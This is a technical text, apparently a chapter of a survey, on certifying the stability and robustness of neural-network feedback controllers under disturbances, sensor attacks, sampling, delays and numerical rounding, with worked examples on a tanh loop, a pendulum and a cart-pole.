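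A certificate of plain stability covers no disturbances. Its supply rate is zero, so for a disturbance d at the actuator, the matrix Q in the dissipativity condition has a block of zeros where d multiplies itself. A negative semidefinite matrix with a zero on its diagonal has only zeros in that row and column, so PE must be zero. If P is positive definite, E must also be zero, and d cannot affect the state. Engineers therefore prove plain stability with d = 0. The loop will usually tolerate small disturbances, but the certificate gives no bound on their size.

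The two pendulum certificates of Junnarkar and colleagues each cover one kind of torque perturbation. The gain certificate covers an additional torque of up to 0.075 newton metres, and the robust-stability certificate covers an error of up to 25% in the commanded torque. When the controller commands the full 0.75 newton metres, a 25% cut removes 0.19 newton metres, more than twice what the gain certificate allows. The robust-stability certificate allows no additional torque when the command is zero. Neither certificate includes a term for sensor errors, so neither covers a falsified angle measurement.

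### Margins in the tanh loop

In the loop x' = x − 2 tanh(x), one can work out the tolerated perturbations exactly. Add a disturbance d to the command:

x' = x − 2 tanh(x) + d.

The interval |x| ≤ r is invariant if |d| never exceeds 2 tanh(r) − r, because the disturbance then cannot push the state outwards at either end. This bound is largest at r = 0.881, where it equals 0.533. A state that starts within 0.881 of zero therefore stays there under any disturbance of up to 0.533 in magnitude, however it varies over time. Under a constant disturbance of 0.6, x' is at least 0.067 for every positive x, so even a state that starts at zero eventually passes 1.915 and diverges.

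Suppose the attacker instead falsifies the measurement, so that the command is −2 tanh(x + v). At x = r, the most harmful error makes the state look smaller than it is. The interval |x| ≤ r is invariant if 2 tanh(r − |v|) ≥ r. The largest error this allows is again 0.533, but for the interval |x| ≤ 1.414. If both attacks happen at once, the loop stays bounded as long as the largest disturbance and the largest sensor error sum to at most 0.533. Two certificates that each assume the other attack is absent would not show this combined limit.

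The table compares c = 2 with c = 1.313, the weight that projection returns when the reward favours low effort. The columns headed "within ±1" give the largest perturbation under which |x| ≤ 1 remains invariant, as the original specification requires. For the other columns, the state only has to stay in some interval around zero.

| Perturbation | c = 2, within ±1 | c = 2, any interval | c = 1.313, within ±1 | c = 1.313, any interval |
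|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance at the actuator | 0.523 | 0.533 | 0 | 0.107 |
| Error in the measurement | 0.451 | 0.533 | 0 | 0.107 |
| Increase in the plant's growth rate | 52% | under 100% | 0 | under 31% |
| Reduction of the weight c | 34% | under 50% | 0 | under 24% |

At c = 1.313, x = 1 is an equilibrium, and any outward push from it, however small, sends the state to infinity. The controller therefore has no margin at that point against any of the four attacks. Closer to zero, it tolerates actuator disturbances of up to 0.107, a fifth of what the controller with c = 2 tolerates.

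An attack on the weights can have the same effect as an attack on the sensor or actuator. Adding b to the bias inside the neuron changes the command to −c tanh(x + b), as a constant sensor error of b would. Adding b to the output has the same effect as a constant actuator disturbance of b. In a network with many layers, the correspondence is less direct because changing one weight alters the command by an amount that depends on the state.

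### Putting the margin into the constraint

If the loop has to withstand disturbances, the constraint used in training should include them. To keep |x| ≤ 1 invariant under any actuator disturbance of up to 0.3, the tanh loop needs c tanh(1) ≥ 1.3, or c ≥ 1.707. Projection then stops at 1.707 instead of 1.313, so the controller has the required margin even if the reward drives c to its lower bound. At that bound, the margin increases control effort, measured as the integral of u² over one unit of time from x = 1, from 1.00 to about 1.36.

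For larger systems, Junnarkar and colleagues derive matrix inequalities for invariance under a bounded disturbance. Let x⁺ be the next state and D the largest allowed size of d. They look for numbers a and b, neither of them negative, such that

V(x⁺) ≤ aV(x) + b|d|² and aρ + bD² ≤ ρ.

The first inequality must hold for every output that the quadratic constraints allow the nonlinear parts to produce. If V(x) ≤ ρ and |d| ≤ D, the first and second inequalities together imply V(x⁺) ≤ ρ, so the state cannot leave the sublevel set.

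With the controller u = −1.5x, the doubling plant's state moves from x to 0.5x + d. For V = x², the values a = 0.5 and b = 2 satisfy the first inequality, because 0.5x² + 2d² − (0.5x + d)² equals (0.5x − d)². The second inequality requires ρ ≥ 4D², so the interval |x| ≤ 2D is invariant, as is every larger interval centred on zero. No smaller interval around zero is invariant, since a constant disturbance of D drives the state towards 2D.

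These conditions cover an attacker who watches the loop and chooses each disturbance in response, using any strategy, because they hold at every state in the set and for every allowed disturbance. An engineer who tests by simulation would have to guess the attacker's strategy.

### What an L2 gain guarantees under attack

A bound γ on the L2 gain is useful for a disturbance with finite energy, such as a gust of wind that dies down, because the output energy is then finite too. But an attacker may never stop, and the energy of a persistent attack grows without limit.

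Dividing the gain inequality by the length of the run shows that, over a long run, the root-mean-square output is at most γ times the root-mean-square disturbance, because the effect of the starting state averages out. In the pendulum study, the gain γ is 100 and the disturbance can be as large as 0.075 newton metres throughout the run, so the bound is 7.5. The output consists of the angle in radians and the angular velocity in radians per second, so a pendulum hanging motionless below its pivot has an output of size 3.14. The bound would therefore still hold even if an attack knocked the pendulum over and it never came back up. For this bound to keep the root-mean-square output below 0.5, the disturbance would have to stay below 0.005 newton metres, a fifteenth of the allowed size.

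A bound on energy also limits peaks only loosely. For a disturbance of 0.075 over 100 steps, or one second, the bound permits a total squared output of 5,625, which could all fall in a single step with an output of size 75.

The separate invariance condition protects the pendulum by keeping its state in the certified region. Proving the gain alone does not establish this guarantee.

A small gain can give a useful bound on the state. For c = 2, the tanh loop has a gain of at most 1.91 from the disturbance to x while |x| ≤ 1. A constant disturbance of 0.5 therefore produces a root-mean-square state of at most 0.96, and the loop settles at 0.67. This bound still depends on the state staying in that interval, which it does because the disturbance is below 0.523.

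### Persistent attacks on a cart-pole

For a persistent attack, the natural question is how far the state can go if every error stays below a fixed size. Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, answer it by searching for a range of measurements that the loop cannot leave. Starting with a small range, they repeat three steps:

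1. A network verifier bounds the commands that the controller can give for measurements in the range.
2. From the plant's response, they compute the largest measurements that such commands and attacks can produce.
3. If these measurements lie in the range, the proof is complete. Otherwise they enlarge the range and try again, until it exceeds the permitted limits.

If the plant is unstable, the controller is first split into a linear part that stabilizes the plant and a remainder. Suppose the controller for the doubling plant is u = −1.5x + r(x), where |r(x)| ≤ 0.1 while |x| ≤ 1. The next state is then 0.5x + r(x) + d. If the state starts at zero and |d| never exceeds D, then |x| never exceeds 2(0.1 + D) as long as the bound on r holds. The state therefore stays within |x| ≤ 1 for any D up to 0.4.

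Traditional methods instead bound the remainder by a multiple of the state. If r reaches 0.1 at x = 0.25, the bound must be at least 0.4|x|, which allows a remainder of 0.4 at x = 1. The same argument then gives |x| ≤ 2(0.4|x| + D), or |x| ≤ 10D, and covers disturbances only up to 0.1. The method of Wang, Weng and Daniel needs only the range of the commands, so it also works for controllers that have no Lipschitz constant because their output jumps between fixed levels. It proves that the state stays bounded but not that it returns to the equilibrium, which no controller could guarantee under a persistent attack.

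Wang, Weng and Daniel's main experiment uses a linearized model of a pole on a cart and a PPO-trained network with 16 neurons in each hidden layer. The attacker falsifies the measured angle of the pole. An older method based on Lipschitz constants certified attacks of up to 0.014 degrees, however far the pole was allowed to lean. When the lean was limited to 0.7 degrees, the new method certified attacks of up to about 0.074 degrees, 5.3 times as large. The comparison favours the older method, because they estimated the Lipschitz constant by sampling, which can only underestimate it.

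They also designed an attack by using the loop's response to a single error to compute which sign the error should have at each step so that the effects add up at the end. With errors of size 0.07 degrees, a million steps of random errors moved the pole by at most 0.073 degrees. The designed sequence excited the loop's resonance and moved the pole by 0.44 degrees in 2,500 steps, about 29 standard deviations of the random result. Since 0.07 degrees is within the certified size, the true worst case for this model lies between 0.44 and 0.7 degrees.

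A simpler loop shows why random tests miss this. At each step, the state x moves to 0.95x + d, with d between −1 and 1. A constant disturbance of 1 drives the state toward 20. Independent, uniformly random disturbances mostly cancel, giving the state a standard deviation of only about 1.8. The attacker's value of 20 is about 11 standard deviations from zero, so even a very long random simulation would almost certainly not come close to it.

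In another experiment, Wang, Weng and Daniel learned a model of the plant from simulated runs and represented the model's error as an uncertainty block. With 100 runs, the certified attack sizes were close to those for the true linearized model. They estimated the bound on the model error by resampling the data, so the guarantee depends on that estimate being large enough.

### Comparing two trajectories

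An incremental bound limits the distance between two trajectories, rather than the distance from an equilibrium as the bounds so far do. If one trajectory is the normal run and the other is the same run under attack, the bound limits the deviation the attack causes, even when the plant is following a changing reference signal far from equilibrium.

A Lipschitz bound limits how much a small change in the measurement can change the command, but a gain bound around zero does not. For example, a controller that outputs y if |y| < 1 and −y otherwise has a gain of 1 around zero, because its output always has the same magnitude as its input. Yet the measurements 0.999 and 1 produce the commands 0.999 and −1, so an attacker can reverse the command's sign by changing the measurement by 0.001.

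Incremental stability is stricter than ordinary stability. In the tanh loop with c = 2, all trajectories that start within 1.915 of zero converge to it, but nearby trajectories approach each other only where |x| < 0.881. Trajectories that start at x = 1.2 and x = 1.3, for example, first move apart at a rate of about 44% per unit of time, so a deviation that an attack causes there grows before it shrinks.

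Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, define an incremental L2 gain of √γ by

Σ|e − e'|² ≤ γ Σ|d − d'|² + χ(x₀, x₀'),

for any two disturbances d and d', any two starting states and any number of steps, where the primes mark the second trajectory. The function χ is zero when the two runs start at the same state. Because the biases cancel, the test applies even if the equilibrium is unknown or does not exist. Like an ordinary gain, the incremental gain limits the average deviation under a persistent attack but not the peak.

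The full test, an LMI with a multiplier for every neuron, becomes too large for deep networks. The alternative that takes the least computation replaces the whole network with its Lipschitz constant and applies the small-gain condition, which ignores the direction of the network's effect on the state. Suppose the state moves to 0.5x − kφ(x) at each step, where the slope of φ lies between 0 and 1. The difference between two trajectories is then multiplied at each step by a number between 0.5 − k and 0.5, so they converge for every k below 1.5. The small-gain test requires k < 0.5, because the gain from the network's output to the state is 2.

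Wang, Seiler and colleagues keep the information about direction and still avoid the large LMI. A fast Lipschitz routine processes all layers except the last and fixes their multipliers. A smaller LMI then combines the result with the last layer and the plant. A network with 50 layers of 100 neurons accounts for 5,000 rows in the full LMI but only 200 in the reduced one. They tighten the result by alternately updating the network's part and the plant's part. The small-gain test is the special case in which the terms linking the network's input and output are zero.

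The test has two limitations. First, as with the sector [0, 1], it can succeed for an unstable plant only if a linear feedback stabilizes the plant first. Second, trajectories that converge to each other need not converge to a point. Wang, Seiler and colleagues give a counterexample and prove convergence to a common point only under the assumption that at least one trajectory converges.

### Smoother policies under attack

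A designer can also limit the Lipschitz constant of the controller alone. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) tests this on swinging up a pendulum from any position and on the video game Pong. Its networks satisfy their Lipschitz bound for any weights, so training needs no constraint.

The best way to swing up a pendulum involves sharp switches between full torque in opposite directions. The unconstrained network learned these switches, and near one of them a small measurement error reverses the torque. A network with a Lipschitz bound of 4 had smoother transitions and almost the same reward, −157 compared with −153 for the unconstrained network. The attacker knew the simulator and used gradient descent to find a sequence of measurement errors that reduced the reward. With errors of size 0.11, the unconstrained controller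 could no longer hold the pendulum upright, while the bounded one kept it upright with small oscillations. A delay of a tenth of a second had a similar effect. Tightening the bound to 3 made performance worse, probably because no controller that smooth can do the task well.

In Pong, the network takes the screen image as input and moves a paddle. The best possible score is 21. The attacker changes the image to alter the network's output as much as possible. The table gives the smallest average attack that made the network lose, measured by its Euclidean norm over the whole image. The results are averages over four trained networks and 20 random seeds for the games and attacks.

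| Network | Lipschitz bound | Score without attack | Attack needed to beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | none | 20.1 | 19.5 |
| Spectral normalization | 10 | −19.4 | not tested |
| Spectral normalization | 100 | 14.8 | 21.3 |
| Cayley layers | 10 | 17.8 | 154 |
| Sandwich layers | 10 | 19.5 | over 200 |
| Sandwich layers | 100 | 20.2 | 43.3 |

How the bound is imposed matters as much as its value. Spectral normalization scales every weight matrix to a gain of 1 and multiplies the layers' bounds together. The product is usually far above the true Lipschitz constant, because the directions one layer amplifies most are seldom those the next layer amplifies most. Barbara and colleagues gave these networks a nominal bound of 10 but could find no slope steeper than 2.8, and the networks were too smooth to play the game. Sandwich layers use the same kind of quadratic constraint as the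 LMIs for closed loops, and they allow individual layers to have a gain above 1 as long as the whole network respects the bound.

The attack sizes in the table are measurements, not guarantees. Pong's score has no gradient, so the attacker could target only the network's output. An attack that targeted the score might succeed with a smaller perturbation. The certificate bounds the change in the network's output, but it does not guarantee that the controller will win the game or keep a pendulum upright.

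A small Lipschitz constant can be harmful in a feedback loop. The controller −c tanh(x) has Lipschitz constant c, and in the running example the tolerated sensor error grows with c, from 0.107 at c = 1.313 to 0.533 at c = 2. At c = 0 the controller's output is always zero, so false sensor readings cannot affect it, but the plant diverges without control. A guarantee for the loop therefore has to combine the bound on the controller with the plant's dynamics.

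### Attacks on what the camera sees

Many controllers receive their measurements from a second network that interprets images, so a small change to an image can cause a large error in the measurement. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations*, study a car that uses camera images to estimate how well its tyres grip the road, then uses the estimate to set its controller's gains and highest safe speed. If an attacker makes a snowy road look sunny, the car drives too fast to stay stable.

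Their defence is randomized smoothing. They add random noise to the image many times, classify each noisy copy and take the most frequent answer. A small change to the image can shift the frequencies only slightly, so the answer is safe for every change whose Euclidean norm is at most

τ = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p the frequency of the winning label and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal distribution function. In the usual version, q is the frequency of the runner-up. Yang, Kim and colleagues count only labels that would be dangerous. Mistaking light rain for heavy rain merely slows the car down, but mistaking it for sunshine does not. Suppose 90% of the copies give light rain, 8% heavy rain and 2% sunshine, with σ = 0.25. Counting every other label gives a radius of 0.34, and counting only sunshine gives 0.42.

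They tested the system on images from the driving simulator Carla and on two sets of real photographs. On the Carla images, an attack on the unprotected classifier reduced its accuracy from 98.6% to zero and raised their measure of instability from 0 to 200. Smoothing reduced the instability under attack to 6.36. On the photographs, smoothing reduced instability under attack from 37.5 to 19.0 in one set and from 61.5 to 6.8 in the other. These figures are for the noise level that worked best on each set.

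The remaining instability is consistent with the theorem. The certificate applies only if the attack is smaller than τ and the original image is classified correctly, and at least one of these conditions must have failed for some images. The radius is also an estimate, because the frequencies come from a finite number of noisy copies.

In a second version, the network predicts a number for the tyres' grip, and smoothing turns it into an interval. The controller then has to be stable for every value in the interval. Under attack, the measured instability fell from 200 to zero on all three sets, and the permitted speed on the Carla images was 16.8, the same as for the unprotected system without an attack. The theorem covers attacks of any chosen size, because the interval widens with the size. For large enough attacks, the interval is so wide that the only safe speed is zero. The theorem assumes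 a known bound on the prediction error for clean images. It covers only the estimate of grip, so the measurements of the car's position and heading have to be correct.

The standard smoothing proof for a single image does not apply to a run of many steps, because an attacker can adapt each change to the noise and the results of earlier steps. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains this problem and extends the proof to cover such attacks, which gives a guarantee on the total reward but not on stability.

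Another approach builds the bound into the image network. *Robust Design of Deep Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) imposes conditions from dissipativity theory on each layer. Aquino, Rahnama and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks in Neural Networks Using Incremental Dissipativity*, apply such a condition to differences. With Δx the change in a layer's input and Δy the change in its output, they require

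Δx · Δy − δ|Δy|² − ν|Δx|² ≥ 0,

where δ > 0 and ν are constants that the designer chooses. A layer has no memory and stores no energy, so the supply rate has to be nonnegative for every pair of inputs, and no storage function is needed. For one input and one output, the condition confines the slope to a range that need not be symmetric around zero. A Lipschitz bound is the symmetric case.

The condition consists of an LMI for each layer and a further matrix inequality that combines the layers. To avoid solving SDPs during training, Aquino and colleagues replace each LMI with a stricter limit on the norm of the layer's weight matrix. They tested a three-layer network on handwritten digits and the larger network AlexNet on small colour photographs, using two standard gradient attacks. On both, the constrained network classified attacked images more accurately than an ordinary network and one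 trained with a standard penalty on large weights, and its advantage generally grew with the strength of the attack. These results are evidence of better resistance, but they do not certify the labels, because a small change in the output can still change the label if two classes have nearly equal scores.

A bound on the image network can be used in a proof about the feedback loop. Suppose the network estimates the state x of the tanh loop from an image. Its error on clean images is at most 0.1, and its output changes by at most 10 times the norm of a change to the image. An attack of size ε then causes a sensor error of at most 0.1 + 10ε. With c = 2, the loop tolerates a sensor error of up to 0.533, so the proof covers attacks of size up to 0.043 if the state starts within 1.414 of zero. With c = 1.313, the loop tolerates only 0.107, and the proof covers attacks up to 0.0007. Training the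 image network to be ten times less sensitive would raise this limit to 0.007, still far below the 0.043 that the stronger controller (c = 2) achieves with the original network.

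## Checking the assumptions before relying on a certificate

A certificate guarantees that the loop is stable only if the plant, the computer and the starting state match the assumptions in the proof. The solver checks only the inequality, so a reviewer has to check the assumptions. To do this, the reviewer needs the controller file that will run on the machine, the matrices P and Λ, the design model with its uncertainty set, and the certified region.

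### Does the plant belong to the design model?

The proof covers only the plants in the uncertainty set. A loop whose plant lies outside the set may still be stable, but the certificate does not show that it is. One warning sign is an oscillation at a frequency the model does not predict. Another is a rise in V when a stability certificate requires it to fall. If V computed from logged states rises by more than measurement noise can explain, at least one assumption is wrong.

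An engineer can justify the set with data. For plants with parameter ranges, Zhang and Xu assume the limits of every matrix entry are known. In practice, the engineer has to measure the parameters and widen the ranges to allow for measurement error, temperature and wear. For an error block with a bounded gain, the engineer compares the plant's response with the model's at many frequencies.

A more detailed model can replace measurements. Junnarkar and colleagues use one for the flexible rod, where they bound the simpler model's error by a gain of 0.1. They support this bound with a plot of the magnitudes of the two models' frequency responses. Magnitudes alone cannot show that the bound holds, because it applies to the difference between the responses, and two responses of equal magnitude but opposite sign differ by twice that magnitude.

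The difference follows from the constants in the paper, although the paper does not define one of them, a mass m_r. If m_r is the 0.1-kilogram mass at the tip of the rod, the error gain peaks at about 0.110, slightly above the assumed bound, so the certificate does not quite cover the flexible rod. The height of the peak depends on the masses and the damping but not on the rod's stiffness. Solving the LMI again with a bound of, say, 0.12 may well give a certificate that covers the rod.

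A more basic limitation is that measurements can show that a plant is outside the assumed set but cannot prove that it belongs to it. Suppose an engineer tests a plant at 10 and 20 radians per second, and it has a vibration mode at 15 with a damping ratio of 0.001 and a peak error gain of 1. The error gain at the two tested frequencies is only about 0.002 and 0.003, so the plant seems to satisfy a bound of 0.1, although its peak gain is ten times that. For any finite set of measurements, some plant matches all of them and violates the bound at another frequency, amplitude or temperature.

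Only an assumption about the physics closes this gap. A minimum amount of damping, for example, limits how narrow a resonance can be and so how far apart the test frequencies may lie. The reviewer should ask for this assumption to be stated explicitly. For mass-produced plants, statistics can help too. If 300 randomly chosen units all pass a reliable test, at 95% confidence no more than about 1% of production would fail it.

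It also helps to enlarge the uncertainty set until the LMI has no solution and compare that limit with the measured error. The tanh loop with c = 2 tolerates a 52% increase in the plant's growth rate on |x| ≤ 1. Small mistakes in the error estimate therefore do not matter if measurements fix the rate to within 10%, but almost any mistake could invalidate the certificate if they fix it only to within 50%.

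### Control between samples

The guarantee of Junnarkar and colleagues holds only in continuous time. They hold the inputs constant during each simulation step and state that dissipativity is not guaranteed in that case. The same caveat applies to any digital controller.

The tanh loop shows how much can go wrong. The computer measures the state xₖ, sets the command to −c tanh(xₖ) and holds it for an interval h. Solving x' = x + u with constant u gives the next sample exactly:

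xₖ₊₁ = eʰxₖ − (eʰ − 1)c tanh(xₖ).

Near zero, tanh(x) is close to x, so every sample multiplies the state by c − (c − 1)eʰ. The state shrinks only if this number lies between −1 and 1, which for c > 1 means

h < ln((c + 1)/(c − 1)).

The limit on the sampling interval is ln 3, or about 1.10, for c = 2 and ln(21/19), or about 0.100, for c = 20. Judged by the continuous-time condition, the larger weight is better, because it extends the region of attraction from 1.915 to almost exactly 20. At a sampling interval of 0.2, however, the controller with c = 2 reduces a small deviation by 22% per sample, while the one with c = 20 multiplies it by −3.2. The command then changes sign at every sample, a typical symptom of slow sampling, and the state ends up swinging between about 1.9 and −1.9.

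With c = 2 and any sampling interval below the limit of ln 3, x² falls from one sample to the next for every nonzero state within 1.915 of zero, so the certificate still covers the whole region. This also holds if the interval varies. With more than one state variable, varying the interval can destabilize the loop even if each interval is stable when used alone, because each interval gives a different matrix and a product of stable matrices can grow. A proof for irregular sampling therefore needs a single V that decreases over every interval.

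The reviewer tests the sampling assumption by replacing the continuous-time plant with its exact sampled version and checking the discrete-time inequality. An Euler approximation is a poor substitute because it can be stable when the real loop is not. For c = 2, the Euler model has the multiplier 1 − h, so it is stable for sampling intervals h below 2. At h = 1.5 its multiplier is −0.5, but the exact multiplier is −2.48, so the real loop is unstable. A discrete-time certificate for an Euler model therefore also needs a bound on the discretization error.

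Sampling can also be included directly in the LMI. For linear systems, *Sampled-data implementation of derivative-dependent control using artificial delays* (2018) treats the sampling error as a perturbation and recommends reducing the sampling interval until the LMIs have a solution. *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)* (2025) puts the longest permitted interval in the stability condition of a neural controller. Longer intervals reduce communication but may shrink the certified region.

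### Delays and actuator limits

Reading a sensor, evaluating the network and moving the motor all take time. If the tanh controller acts on the state from τ units of time ago, the loop is stable near zero only for

τ < arccos(1/c)/√(c² − 1).

In a sampled loop, the delay is often one full interval, because the computer applies each command only at the next sample. The limit on h then falls to ln(1 + 1/c).

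| Weight c | Region with continuous control, no delay | Longest sampling interval | Longest interval with one sample of delay | Longest delay with continuous control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.313 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 1.915 | 1.10 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 0.100 | 0.049 | 0.076 |

The time limits in the table guarantee convergence only from states close to zero. For c = 2, one sample of delay cuts the permitted interval by almost two thirds. The reviewer should therefore measure the longest time from a change at the sensor to the motor's response, with the computer under full load, and add it to the model. An excessive delay usually shows up as an oscillation that grows over several swings.

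Zenati and Aouf (2026), in *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach*, include delays in the analysis of a controller that has already been trained. They compare the uncertain loop with a trusted reference loop, describe delays and unmodelled dynamics by integral quadratic constraints, and bound both the energy and the peak of the difference between the two loops' outputs. Their method accepts arbitrary starting states, and they apply it to a single-link robot arm and to a lander descending through the atmosphere of Mars. The reference loop must itself be safe for these bounds to be useful, because they only limit how far the uncertain loop's output can differ from the reference output.

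Actuator limits need a similar check. If the motor in the tanh loop cannot deliver more than 2, the region for c = 20 shrinks from 20 to 2. Outside that region, the command stays at its limit while the state keeps moving away. Junnarkar and colleagues limit the force on the cart to 20 newtons during training but leave this limit out of the LMI and the final simulations. They observe that the force stays below 20 newtons in the runs they plot, but this does not rule out larger forces from other starting states.

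A better test bounds the command over the whole certified region. For linear feedback u = Kx and the region xᵀPx ≤ ρ, the largest command is √(ρKP⁻¹Kᵀ). For a network, a verifier can compute an upper bound. If this bound is below the motor's limit, the limit never takes effect. Otherwise the proof has to account for the limit. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* builds a hard saturation into the controller, because separate input constraints make verification much slower and penalties compete with the Lyapunov condition during training.

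Two additional neurons are enough to represent such a limit exactly. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) gives the formula

u = 1 − ReLU(1.5x + 1) + ReLU(1.5x − 1),

which equals −1.5x between the limits of −1 and 1 and stays at the limit beyond them. An LMI can then treat the saturation like the rest of the network, with the usual sector bounds.

### Equilibrium and starting state

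A Lyapunov function measures distance from one equilibrium. If a constant load of 0.1 acts on the tanh loop with c = 2, the loop settles at about 0.10 instead of zero. A steady offset after the loop has settled is a sign that the equilibrium has moved.

For an uncertain plant, the equilibrium has to be the same for every plant in the uncertainty set. Zhang and Xu ensure this by requiring the network to output exactly zero at the origin. A robot arm holding up an unknown weight does not meet this condition, since each possible weight needs a different torque at rest. The reviewer should solve for the equilibrium at several extreme parameter values. If it moves, the proof needs either a disturbance term to account for the difference or an incremental certificate, which does not require a known equilibrium.

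The starting state includes the controller's memory. Suppose the plant has one state x, the controller has one memory state ξ, and the certified region is

V = x² − 1.6xξ + ξ² ≤ 1.

The region extends to |x| = 1.67 if the memory ξ has its best value, 0.8x, but only to |x| = 1 if ξ is zero. If a restart leaves ξ = −0.9 in memory, even x = 0.9 is far outside the region, with V = 2.9. This is not visible in plots that show only the plant's states. A controller that works after a cold start but fails after a restart, or after a switch from manual control, may have this problem.

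Prescribing the memory's initial value and evaluating V with it fixes this. If V is quadratic and the required starting states form a box, it is enough to check the corners, because a convex function on a box is largest at a corner. For a box of angles and velocities centred on zero, with the memory at zero, V is equal at opposite corners, so only two of the four need checking. Every local bound used in the proof must also hold throughout the region itself.

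### Does the network have a unique output?

If the equation inside an implicit network has several solutions, the command depends on where the iteration starts. If the iteration fails to converge, the command is whatever value it reached when time ran out.

The dissipativity condition does not rule this out because, as Junnarkar and colleagues point out, it contains only the non-strict version of the uniqueness condition ΛK₅ + K₅ᵀΛ − 2Λ < 0. The reviewer can check that the largest eigenvalue of the matrix on the left is clearly negative for the final weights. Running the iteration from several starting guesses can quickly reveal a failure but cannot rule one out. The iteration also has to finish within the sampling interval, and the proof should treat the error that remains when it stops as a disturbance.

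Rounding the weights of an implicit network can destroy the uniqueness of its output. In *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks*, Li, Leong and Chaffey (2026) define the margin m of a network with weight matrix W as the smallest eigenvalue of I − (W + Wᵀ)/2. If rounding changes W by a matrix ΔW whose norm is less than m, the rounded network still has a unique output and its solver still converges at a suitable step size. This holds because ΔW can lower the smallest eigenvalue by at most its norm, so the margin stays positive.

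A network for handwritten digits had a margin of 0.227. It diverged when its weights were rounded to three or four bits and converged with five or more. Training that took the rounding into account made it converge with four bits. With eight bits, the change in the weights due to rounding, ΔW, had a norm of 0.035, which guarantees that the neuron outputs change by at most 18%. The actual change was much smaller.

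The norm of ΔW should come from the actual rounded weights. The worst-case formula for 64 neurons and eight bits gives 0.25, which exceeds this margin. Passing the test shows only that the network has a well-defined output, so closed-loop stability needs a separate check with the same rounded weights.

### Does the inequality really hold?

SDP solvers work with rounded numbers and stop when the error falls below a tolerance. A solver may therefore return a matrix whose largest eigenvalue is 10⁻⁹ when the proof requires it to be negative semidefinite, and the proof then fails. Projection makes this more likely because it leaves the weights on the edge of the certified set. In the tanh loop, the edge for |x| ≤ 1 is c ≈ 1.3130353. Rounding c to 1.313 puts the weight just outside the set, and at x = 1 the state then moves outwards at a rate of 0.00003.

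Some LMIs leave no room for numerical error. For example, the matrix with rows (1, z) and (z, 2) is positive semidefinite only if |z| ≤ √2, and the one with rows (2z, 2) and (2, z) only if z ≥ √2. Only z = √2 satisfies both conditions, and no finite decimal equals √2. *Certifying solutions of degenerate semidefinite programs* (2024) gives a method for certifying from an approximate solution that such a problem has an exact one. For a controller, it is simpler to avoid the difficulty by requiring a strict margin, such as E ≤ −10⁻⁶I instead of E ≤ 0.

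The reviewer then needs a check that accounts for its own rounding, which a Cholesky factorization in floating-point arithmetic can provide. According to a theorem used in *Nonlinear Craig Interpolant Generation* (2019), a successful factorization proves that the matrix is positive semidefinite up to a small, computable error. For a matrix with D rows, the main term of this error is about (D + 1) times the trace times the computer's relative rounding error. With 200 rows, a trace of 1,000 and double precision, this is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, so a margin of 10⁻⁶ is ample.

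*Abstract Interpretation with Higher-Dimensional Ellipsoids and Conic Extrapolation* (2015) instead factorizes the matrix in interval arithmetic, which replaces every number with a range that contains its true value. It too needs a margin, because finite precision cannot confirm that a matrix is definite when it is only barely so. For polynomial systems, *Computer-assisted proofs for Lyapunov stability via Sums of Squares certificates* (2020) turns a numerical certificate into an exact one with rational coefficients. Solving the whole SDP with unlimited precision also works in principle, but *Synthesizing Invariant Clusters for Polynomial Programs by Semidefinite Programming* (2019) notes that this is feasible only for small problems.

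All of these checks should use the weights exactly as the controller stores them. The controller never uses P and Λ, so the reviewer may round them to convenient values as long as the inequality still holds.

The change of variables that recovers the weights from the LMI's solution can also introduce error, because it inverts factors of I − RZ, which may be nearly singular. Suppose R and Z are single numbers with Z = 1 and R = 1.0001, so that 1 − RZ = −0.0001. An error of 0.00001 in R then changes this difference by 10%, and much of that error carries over to the recovered weights. Very large weights are a warning sign. The decisive test is whether the recovered weights satisfy the original dissipativity condition when inserted into it directly, without any change of variables.

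### Rounding while the controller runs

Even an exact proof about the stored weights assumes that the network computes with real numbers, whereas a deployed network usually uses floating-point arithmetic. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that this difference can matter. They took image classifiers that a verifier had declared robust and darkened test images until the verifier could only just certify them. They then searched for tiny changes within the certified limits that altered the label. They succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, including at least one for each of the five software implementations they tried.

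Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) found in *No Soundness in the Real World* that more careful arithmetic in the verifier does not solve this. The result of a sum depends on the order and precision of the additions. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, computed from left to right in single precision, gives 0 instead of 1. The researchers built networks with hidden behaviour that appears only on hardware that adds in a certain order or precision, and every verifier they tested missed it. A certificate therefore has to name the hardware and software for which it holds.

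Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, gives a sound certification method for one class of networks. It keeps the Lipschitz constant of the ideal network and adds a separate bound on how far rounding can move the output. On ordinary classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for perturbations of about two millionths or less. But when he added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelled it in the next layer, 24 of the 9,549 certificates for test images were false, though accuracy hardly fell.

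These studies concern classifiers, but the same trick works in a feedback loop. Suppose the controller computes −2 tanh(x) as (10⁶ − 2 tanh(x)) − 10⁶. The two expressions are equal in exact arithmetic, so the certificate stays valid. But single-precision numbers near 10⁶ are 0.0625 apart, so the command rounds to zero whenever |x| is below about 0.016, and the state can no longer settle at zero.

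In most controllers, rounding errors are tiny compared with other disturbances. A loop with enough stability margin tolerates them, but one at the edge of the certified set may not. Comparing the controller's outputs in single and double precision at many states can reveal large errors, but a proof needs a bound on the error over the whole region. That bound then enters the certificate as a disturbance. Because computers round the values of tanh, Murray's method does not cover it, and a tanh controller needs an additional error bound for that function.

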